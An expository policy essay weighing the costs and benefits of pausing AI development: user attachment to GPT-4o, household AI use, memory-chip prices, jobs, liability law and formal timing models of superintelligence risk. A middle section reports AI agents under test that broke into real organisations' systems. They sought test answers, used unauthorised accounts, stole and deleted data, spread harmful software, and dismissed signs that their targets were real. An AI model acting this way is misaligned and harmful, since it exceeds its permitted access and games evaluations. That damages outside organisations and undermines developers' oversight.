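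In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Others grieved for the model as a friend, and some had given it a name. Lai also found that people who were angry about losing their choice of model demanded rights for users more often. About half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" made such demands, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. The comparison is only suggestive because 31 posts is a small sample.

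The protest grew when the final retirement came. Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a small OpenAI model sort them by content. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o:

- 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship
- 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers
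- 29% appealed to users' rights or fair treatment
- 28% argued that nothing equivalent was available
- 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared working history.

A post could count towards two reasons.

It is less clear what these people had lost. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT-4o with its successors, concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have missed a familiar manner and a shared history more than any measurable warmth. Not every complaint was about feelings. Among the Japanese and English comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one user reported crying all morning, while another objected that the new version reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

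The protesters were a tiny minority of users. The larger collection of posts came from 6,270 accounts, and ChatGPT already had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023. Many people who minded the change presumably never posted about it, but the posts don't show how many. Some of the attachment also may not have been good for the people who felt it. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. An economist who offered these users money to give up GPT-4o would have recorded a high value whether or not the attachment was good for them.

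The protest is much better evidence against withdrawing AI tools at short notice than against delaying new ones. These users lost an older model because AI development continued, and they wanted to keep it even though the company was offering a newer one. A pause on new models would remove one of the main reasons for retiring old ones, although a company could still drop a model because it was expensive to run or unsafe.

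### Who uses AI, and for what

The people in these episodes were mostly programmers, investors and unusually devoted users, so browsing records give a better idea of what ordinary households would lose. Blank and colleagues used records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Because households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, the researchers predicted adoption from how much time each household had spent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on websites that do things a chatbot can also do, rather than simply comparing adopters with non-adopters.

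The researchers estimate that adoption raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, to roughly 4.5 times its previous level. Their model implies that productive online tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient, but they inferred this gain from how people spent their time, without seeing what they produced. The result also depends on the hard-to-check assumption that households with different browsing habits in 2021 would have had similar trends in leisure without ChatGPT. The records leave out phones, so some of the extra leisure may be time that people used to spend on their phones.

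People mostly used ChatGPT during practical tasks, such as studying, looking for a job or researching a question. Younger and richer households adopted it faster, and the gap widened over time. In an earlier draft, Blank and colleagues estimated that differences in ChatGPT's likely usefulness explained only 2% to 8% of the gap between high-income and low-income households, and 3% to 13% of the gap between young and old. So poorer and older people apparently had other main reasons for using it less. If chatbots disappeared now, younger and richer households would lose the most current use, but older and poorer households would also lose a chance to catch up.

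Blank and colleagues cite a representative American survey from late 2024 in which 33.7% of respondents had used generative AI outside work, and 26.4% of employed respondents had used it at work. Use has grown since then. According to the Stanford estimate, somewhat more than half of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it by March 2026, and over two fifths did not. Non-users are probably more common among older people. Most use is personal. OpenAI has reported that 69% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work.

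Surveys like these count only people who know they use AI. Someone who reads automatic summaries above search results, or whose phone touches up their photos, may sincerely answer that they have never used it, and a patient may never learn that an AI system analyzed her mammogram. The surveys therefore miss some of the people who benefit and can't show how many there are. Much of this hidden use relies on narrow systems or on models that already exist, so a pause on new frontier models would mostly not affect it.

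### Losing a tool and not getting a better one

None of these episodes closely matches what most pause proposals would do. Italians lost a tool they were already using, and part of the harm came from interrupted projects and time spent looking for a way around the block. People who don't get next year's model because of a pause would keep their habits, saved instructions and half-finished work. A closer comparison is Google's chatbot Bard, which Bertomeu and colleagues mention was unavailable in Europe until July 13, 2023. Europeans went without a product that people elsewhere already had, but they lost nothing they were already using. We would learn more about a pause from studying what they missed than from any study of the Italian block.

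Waiting for upgrades could still do more harm in the long run than losing a tool. The disruption from losing a tool eases as people adjust, but the losses from slower upgrades build up over time. A study lasting four weeks, or four days, will capture most of the disruption and almost none of those losses.

People can also postpone work when they lose access only briefly. The cryptocurrency traders released their programs a few days late. Italians widely expected ChatGPT to return, so few had reason to change careers or redesign a business, as they might in a long halt.

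Some of the Italian losses may have come from competing with French firms that still had ChatGPT, and a worldwide halt would eliminate those losses. But a worldwide halt would also be much harder to get around, because a virtual private network helps only if some other country still offers the service.

The Italian studies cover spring 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and often wrong about code. Programmers now hand whole projects to AI agents, so losing access today would probably do far more damage than those studies found. That is a strong reason to keep existing tools running during a pause, but much weaker evidence about the value of the next model.

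The largest benefits, such as new cures, would not show up in any of this evidence either. If a pause kept researchers from finding a drug in 2035, GitHub activity would not fall as a result. Economists could measure the effects of the Italian block only by comparing Italy with France, where access continued, and a worldwide halt would leave no country for such a comparison.

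## Costs that AI development already puts on bystanders

The Italians who lost ChatGPT had chosen to use it, but AI development also has costs for people who never chose to take part. An *external cost* falls on someone who had no part in the choice that causes it. For example, when a café stays open until three in the morning, the owner earns money and the neighbours lose sleep. Because she doesn't have to compensate them, she will probably stay open later than she otherwise would.

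Suppose the same café outbids a baker for the lease on the shop next door. The baker is worse off, but the landlord gains the extra rent. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and they usually don't count it as waste, because one person's loss is another's gain. It can still be unfair, particularly if the losers are poorer than the winners. More expensive phones and lost jobs are mostly effects of this kind. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is more like the café's noise, which harms people directly rather than through prices.

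### Phones, computers and electricity

AI data centers use the same basic types of memory chip as phones and laptops. AI orders and multiyear contracts now tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity, according to the December forecast from the market research firm IDC, reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost $586 in 2026, up 28.7% in a year, and $682 in 2027. It expects the average computer in the last quarter of 2026 to cost about a third more than a year earlier.

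These averages overstate the price increase for any particular phone. They imply a rise of about 50% from 2025 to 2027, but IDC assumes that the major brands will raise prices by 10% to 30%. Much of the remaining increase comes from manufacturers shipping fewer cheap phones, which raises the average even if no price changes, as Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) explains. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to ship about 180 million in 2027. Some buyers will also pay the old price for a phone with less memory.

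IDC expects smartphone sales of $650 billion in 2027. If the memory shortage makes every phone 10% to 30% more expensive, buyers will pay roughly $59 billion to $150 billion extra that year. The upper end is close to the estimated $172 billion a year in benefits that American users get from generative AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because much of what phone buyers lose goes to memory makers, whose revenue IDC expects to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. The calculation also leaves out people who can no longer afford a phone. IDC expects shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 3% in the United States, where more people buy premium phones or pay in instalments.

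There is strong evidence that AI is the main cause of the surge in memory prices. IDC blamed the AI build-out in February (The Straits Times, *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*, 2026), and the contracts show that the chips are going to AI. The size of the effect is less certain. IDC's February forecast was that phone prices would rise by 14% in 2026, half the rise it now expects, and that memory prices would settle by the middle of 2027. It now expects no relief before the second half of 2028. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects phone shipments to fall half as much in 2027 as IDC does.

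A pause would help phone buyers only if it reduced orders for memory. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium on data centers would probably reduce them. A limit on training runs might reduce them much less, because companies also need memory to serve the users they already have.

AI's effect on electricity demand is also well documented. Data centers of all kinds used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024 and accounted for about half of the growth in American demand, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Al Bayan's *الطاقة الشمسية تتصدر نمو الإمدادات لأول مرة عالمياً* (2026). Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reports that the IEA expects data centers to account for a similar share of the growth for the rest of the decade.

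The effect on household electricity bills is much harder to determine, because a new data center can raise or lower them. For example, if a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and divides the cost among a million homes, each pays $100. If a new data center contributes $20 million a year, each home's share falls to $80. But if the utility also has to spend another $50 million a year on lines for the data center, each home pays $130. The result depends on local rules about who pays for the grid. Fuel prices also affect bills, and American natural gas has become more expensive. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare similar areas with and without new data centers. The IEA's demand figures don't isolate it, so the claim that AI has raised household bills is less well supported than the claim that it has raised phone prices.

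AI development also harms some people who live near power plants. American coal use rose in 2025, partly because gas cost more and partly because the Trump administration pushed to keep old coal plants open to meet demand from data centers. Breathing the smoke is an external cost in the strictest sense, since nobody gains from it.

### Jobs

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs in the United States that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimates that construction linked to data centers employs 319,000 more people than the industry's trend since 2022 would predict. The difference between these figures doesn't measure AI's net effect on jobs because, as IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) points out, they cover different periods, and one is a count of announcements while the other is an estimate of growth above a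 trend. The gains and losses also go to different people, since few laid-off graphic designers become electricians.

The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. But the count also misses companies that quietly stop hiring. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas separately counted 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's real effect on employment is unlikely to have swung that much in six months, so these tallies probably depend a good deal on how employers explain layoffs.

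Comparisons between firms suggest a small effect overall. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of firms that use AI had reduced their staff over the previous year, as had 12% of firms that don't. Growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, which would hide some losses in this comparison. Goldman Sachs used a model to estimate that AI reduces American job growth by about 25,000 a month where it replaces workers and adds about 9,000 where it assists them, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month comes to about 190,000 jobs a year, or roughly 0.1% of American employment.

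Job losses are easier to see in particular occupations. Employment in American call centers is 39% below its trend, according to Goldman. In the OECD survey, 47% of employers who attributed staff cuts at least partly to AI said that inexperienced workers suffered more, while only 9% said that experienced workers did.

Most of these losses come from employers using AI that already exists. A pause on new models would not bring the call center jobs back, though it might slow further losses. A moratorium on data centers would end much of the extra construction work.

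### Break-ins by AI agents under test

In 2026 several AI companies found that agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. The companies wanted to learn what their models could do, and the organisations didn't know they were exposed to the tests.

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the credentials its services use. The company found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised users to change their access keys. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. They had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. OpenAI later said that the models had also used four accounts on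 four other online services. According to Fortune (2026), the technology company Modal Labs said that OpenAI's agent had reached its systems too.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for help rather than suing. He requested the release of the agents' records and, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its restricted security tools, but by the end of July it had not publicly agreed to either request, as TechSpot reported.

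The Australian government waited much longer to learn of a break-in. On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told the government on September 10, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody opened the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

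The agent saw internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The breach was one of at least four of Australian government websites. In TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh said, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." OpenAI is not expected to face penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

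The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its records. On July 24 it identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company notified the organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything, and Anthropic began helping them with repairs. The report does not mention compensation.

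These cases did more tangible damage. One model took user data in bulk from a company and deleted records. Another published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security firm's database. In September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, and said it had notified everyone affected. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it now concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real.

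The known harm from all these break-ins is small compared with the effect on phone prices. They matter more as examples of companies imposing risk on strangers, since the damage could easily have been worse. The incidents on record are also a minimum. They came to light largely because the companies looked for them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify victims, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification. Anthropic's second search offers some reassurance, since it covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

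A pause on training would spare outsiders from tests of more capable agents, but it would not by itself prevent such incidents, because companies would keep testing and using the agents they have.

### Lawsuits and liability

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance (conduct that harms a whole community) and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled yet.

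California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, and giving up profits could cost much more. But the civil penalties would not compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

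Other suits concern ChatGPT as a product. At least eight states had already sued over alleged harm to children and other users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Most of the alleged victims used the chatbot, so they aren't bystanders, but according to some of the complaints, it coached people to hurt others. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the perpetrator of a mass school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The victims of the shooting may never have used ChatGPT, but the province may find it hard to prove that a report would have prevented the shooting.

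The central legal question is whether a victim must show that the developer was careless. Under *negligence*, the usual rule in American law, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and an article in Tech Policy Press proposes treating advanced AI the same way. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the most general and flexible tool the courts have. English law has a similar strict liability rule from *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers whether that rule could cover an escaped AI agent, which may depend on whether the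 developer could have foreseen that type of harm.

Strict liability would make it easier for victims of the break-ins to win compensation, because an outsider would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory. But Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), argues that courts can often infer fault from the circumstances, as they might if a driverless car ran a red light. Strict liability could also give organisations less reason to protect themselves. Anthropic reported that its models had used only basic methods, so ordinary security measures might have kept them out of some of the systems they entered. Hugging Face had a harder task, because OpenAI's models exploited some previously unknown flaws.

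Some American rules and proposals would change who pays for harm caused by AI. California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents developers from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Scarcella and Merken, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, shielding developers from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. That might reveal more incidents, but victims could lose their claim to compensation. Australia is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

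None of these rules could cover the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that much on prevention and no more. The public bears the other $9 billion of expected harm.

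Governments could require AI companies to insure against damage they couldn't afford to pay for, though insurers have limited money too. Governments could also impose heavy penalties for near misses, which would make companies pay for the risk before a disaster. Lawsuits afterward couldn't address an extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to compensate.

When AI companies outbid phone makers for memory chips, people pay more for phones. Lawsuits don't help these buyers either, because outbidding is legal. Governments would need to use taxes or subsidies to compensate them.

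### Benefits that bystanders did not ask for

AI also benefits people who never asked for it. A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing that AI helped to find it, and biologists everywhere can use free databases of protein shapes that AI has predicted. When OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in a piece of commercial software, OpenAI told the maker, so other customers could get the fix. That benefit is mixed, since the models had used one of the flaws to get onto the internet.

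AI harmed Hugging Face, but the company also used AI to detect the attack and to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

AI companies also attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, which helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). As a result, even residents who have never used a chatbot may get better schools or roads.

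A pause would slow new discoveries and models, but it would not take away discoveries already published or models already downloaded. It could cut California's tax revenue fairly quickly, because investors are paying for expected growth. Discoveries and free models can spread almost anywhere, but none of that tax revenue reaches the people in Africa and the Middle East who can no longer afford a phone.

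## Models that weigh delayed benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Researchers can't use surveys, outages or lawsuits to measure the largest benefits and harms at stake in a pause, because no AI has cured ageing or wiped out humanity. Philosophers and economists have built formal models instead. These models can't prove their assumptions, but they can show which ones matter most. The two that matter far more than the rest are whether to count people who don't exist yet and how much longer AI would let existing people live.

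### If future generations count

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated how many potential lives are lost when humanity takes longer to develop advanced technology. Our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses only 1% of that time. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years, and the longest pauses anyone proposes would last decades.

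This argument works only if failing to create a happy person is a real loss. Many people doubt that it is, since nobody exists to suffer the loss. On a *person-affecting view*, the only interests that count are those of people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive, but the trillions who would never be born add nothing to the harm. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance safety against speed, because existing people die while they wait for new technology.

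Even people who care about future generations shouldn't delay superintelligence forever if waiting is dangerous too. Each decade brings some chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed that background risk against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. In his model, the best time to launch is when further safety work stops reducing the AI risk faster than the background risk builds up. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than that.

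### Growth against extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled how much extinction risk faster economic growth would justify. The figures here come from his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), rather than the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

Imagine a machine that makes everybody about 10% richer for each year it runs, but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

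δ × *v* < *g*

where *g* is the growth rate (10%), δ is the yearly chance of extinction (1%), and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. Americans' attitudes to risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, and they spend about $40,000 a year each, so *v* is about 6. Since 1% × 6 is less than 10%, they should switch the machine on. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for more money. They should stop when it reaches 10.

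How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's spending does the same amount of good whether they start out poor or rich. People would have to become 55 times richer before *v* reached 10, so they should run the machine for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra spending loses value faster, and well-being can't rise above a fixed ceiling however rich people become. They should then stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the machine on, for either value of γ.

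Jones also modeled a single decision in which all of the extinction risk comes at the start. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and γ is 2, society should accept no more than a 4.9% chance of extinction. Infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%. But if AI both speeds up growth and halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the limit rises to 29%. Longer life raises the limit so much because, in the model, its value doesn't diminish the way the value of extra money does, and a smaller chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a chance of dying from AI. The economic case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

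The model leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than that, and counting it as worse would lower all of his limits on acceptable risk.

Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model by adding the option of a pause. He assumed that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that a six-month pause lowers that chance to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did more harm than good because it delayed the growth. It helped only when extra spending lost its value slowly and either the pause cut the risk to 0.9% or society gave a lot of weight to the future. Houlden later found an error in his code for calculating the ideal length of a pause, and the corrected version favoured pausing in some cases. He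 warns readers not to take the numbers too literally.

### Converting the value of chatbots into a risk of death

The amount people would pay for their own safety also lets us compare the everyday value of AI with its danger. Governments use a *value of a statistical life* to decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building. It is the total that a large group would pay to prevent one expected death among its members. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value is $10 million. American policymakers use about that figure, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

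Figures from Jones and from the Stanford researchers who surveyed AI users can be combined to express the value of AI tools as an equivalent risk of death, though neither makes this conversion. The average user valued AI tools at about $1,500 a year in March 2026. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is equivalent to a 1-in-6,700 chance of death. The median user's $140 a year is equivalent to about 1 in 70,000. If a life is valued at $14 million, the figures are about 1 in 9,300 and 1 in 100,000.

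So the average user should be willing to give up every AI tool for a year if that would lower her chance of dying by more than about 1 in 7,000. The average person worldwide has roughly that chance of dying in a given week. She would lose less from a pause on new models. Value per user rose by $26.50 a month between the two Stanford surveys, and losing that increase for a year would be equivalent to a risk of death of about 1 in 31,000.

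These estimates are rough because the average depends on the survey's $500 cap, and a value of life derived from Americans' spending is a poor guide for Kenya. But the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If a year's pause cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth several times as much to the average user as a year of all her AI tools. A pause that didn't reduce the risk at all would leave her worse off.

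Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He suggests that a comparable investment against AI risk could be worthwhile, though governments could spend that money on safety research without pausing AI development.

### Risky surgery

The case against a pause is much stronger if AI could save people's lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are alive now. He had found no easy answer on that view in 2003. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves dramatically.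 Whether the comparison holds for people who never agreed to the risk is a separate question.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. Someone with that death rate can expect to live about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400, more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

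(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If success would give people only 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33%. Bostrom's general formula also allows for better lives:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If the launch doubled quality of life, the threshold would rise from 33% to 67%.

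There is no evidence that a superintelligence could keep people alive for 1,400 years, but the threshold stays high even if that outcome is unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of bringing such long lives, and otherwise people get their usual 40 years. Average life expectancy after success is then 176 years, most of which comes from the small chance of a very long life, and the threshold is still 77%. The thresholds are also high because the only alternative to launching now in the model is never launching, whereas most supporters of a pause want to wait until launching is safer.

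### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, AI can be delayed. Each year of delay, safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fixed fraction, but people go on dying of other causes. The table gives the delay that maximises average life expectancy.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
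| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In these models, the optimal delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is slow, more people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

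Bostrom's solution also implies a simple rule for when to launch. If *r* is the rate of safety progress, people should wait until the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

and then launch. With safety research cutting the risk by 10% a year, that level is about 19%, however high the risk was to begin with. In other words, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch a superintelligence that has almost a one-in-five chance of killing them all.

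Further assumptions can lengthen or shorten the ideal delay. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, it grows from 8 months to 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each year further into the future, because the distant centuries they might gain count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, they should launch at once. A final change accounts for risk aversion, since most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. Using a typical estimate of this reluctance from health economics, Bostrom gets a delay of 1.1 years, after which the risk at launch is still about 18%.

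Some results vary much more. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately if all years count equally, but never to launch if people discount the future by 3% a year. Results this sensitive to the discount rate are more useful for comparing assumptions than for choosing a launch date.

Bostrom concludes that the best time to pause is often just after developers have built a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, but before they release it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In his example, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for another year, and slows down after that. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If developers could also choose how fast to build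 the system, they should often build it faster and then pause at the end, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The short pauses mostly follow from the schedule Bostrom assumed. Two pause lengths, 3.6 months and 1.3 years, recur in his results, and they are the points at which he assumed that progress slows. If researchers needed five years to understand a new kind of system, the best pause could be much longer. The strategy also requires developers to study a dangerous system without letting it act on the world. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so developers can't take for granted that they can do this.

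Another version of the model includes safety tests. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, so a few passes are weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a strong warning. The best plan is then to launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a launch date in advance. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge act on the results, which commercial pressure could make difficult.

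### The price of a year's delay

Bostrom's formula can be used to calculate how much safer a one-year delay would have to make AI to be worthwhile, though he doesn't do this himself. If the catastrophe probability is 20%, launching now gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. Waiting a year means that some people die before the launch, so the survivors need better odds. With Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 a year, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the catastrophe probability from 20% to about 18%.

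Bostrom's annual death rate of 1 in 40 is too high for modeling a short pause. He chose it because someone with a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year lives another 40 years on average. Real people face a low risk for decades and a high one in old age. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, or less than a third of Bostrom's rate. With the actual rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. The higher figure counts just the deaths during the delay (0.75% × 0.8 = 0.6%), while the lower one also counts the extra year people live before facing the risk.

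The correction has a much larger effect on the ideal delay. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives 8 months at his death rate and about 11 years at the actual one. The acceptable risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. The correction doesn't change his moral assumptions, and the calculation still counts only people alive today. But the 11-year result assumes that safety research would keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year of the pause, and nobody knows whether it would.

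Matthew Barnett, a prominent online critic of pausing AI, argues that a pause would not clearly benefit people alive today. He supposes that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during those ten years. If AI could have saved them, the pause would expose the average person to an 8.3% chance of death to avoid a 1% chance. By the same reasoning, even a two-year pause that reduced the risk equally would leave the average person worse off, since about 1.7% of people would die during it.

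Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how dangerous AI is. If the starting risk were 20% and the pause halved it, people would avoid a 10% chance of death in exchange for a loss of 8.3%, so the pause would be worthwhile. A defender of faster development, commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, admitted that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

Barnett's figure of 680 million also assumes that a ten-year pause would delay life-saving medicine by ten years, and that this medicine would have saved everyone who died in that time. If medical research continued with narrow AI and existing models, the delay would be shorter. If AI could have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the loss from the pause would fall to about 0.8%, which is less than the 1% risk it removes. His argument is not affected by the years that clinical trials and production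 would take even without a pause, because starting that process a decade later also means finishing it a decade later.

### Who gains from speed

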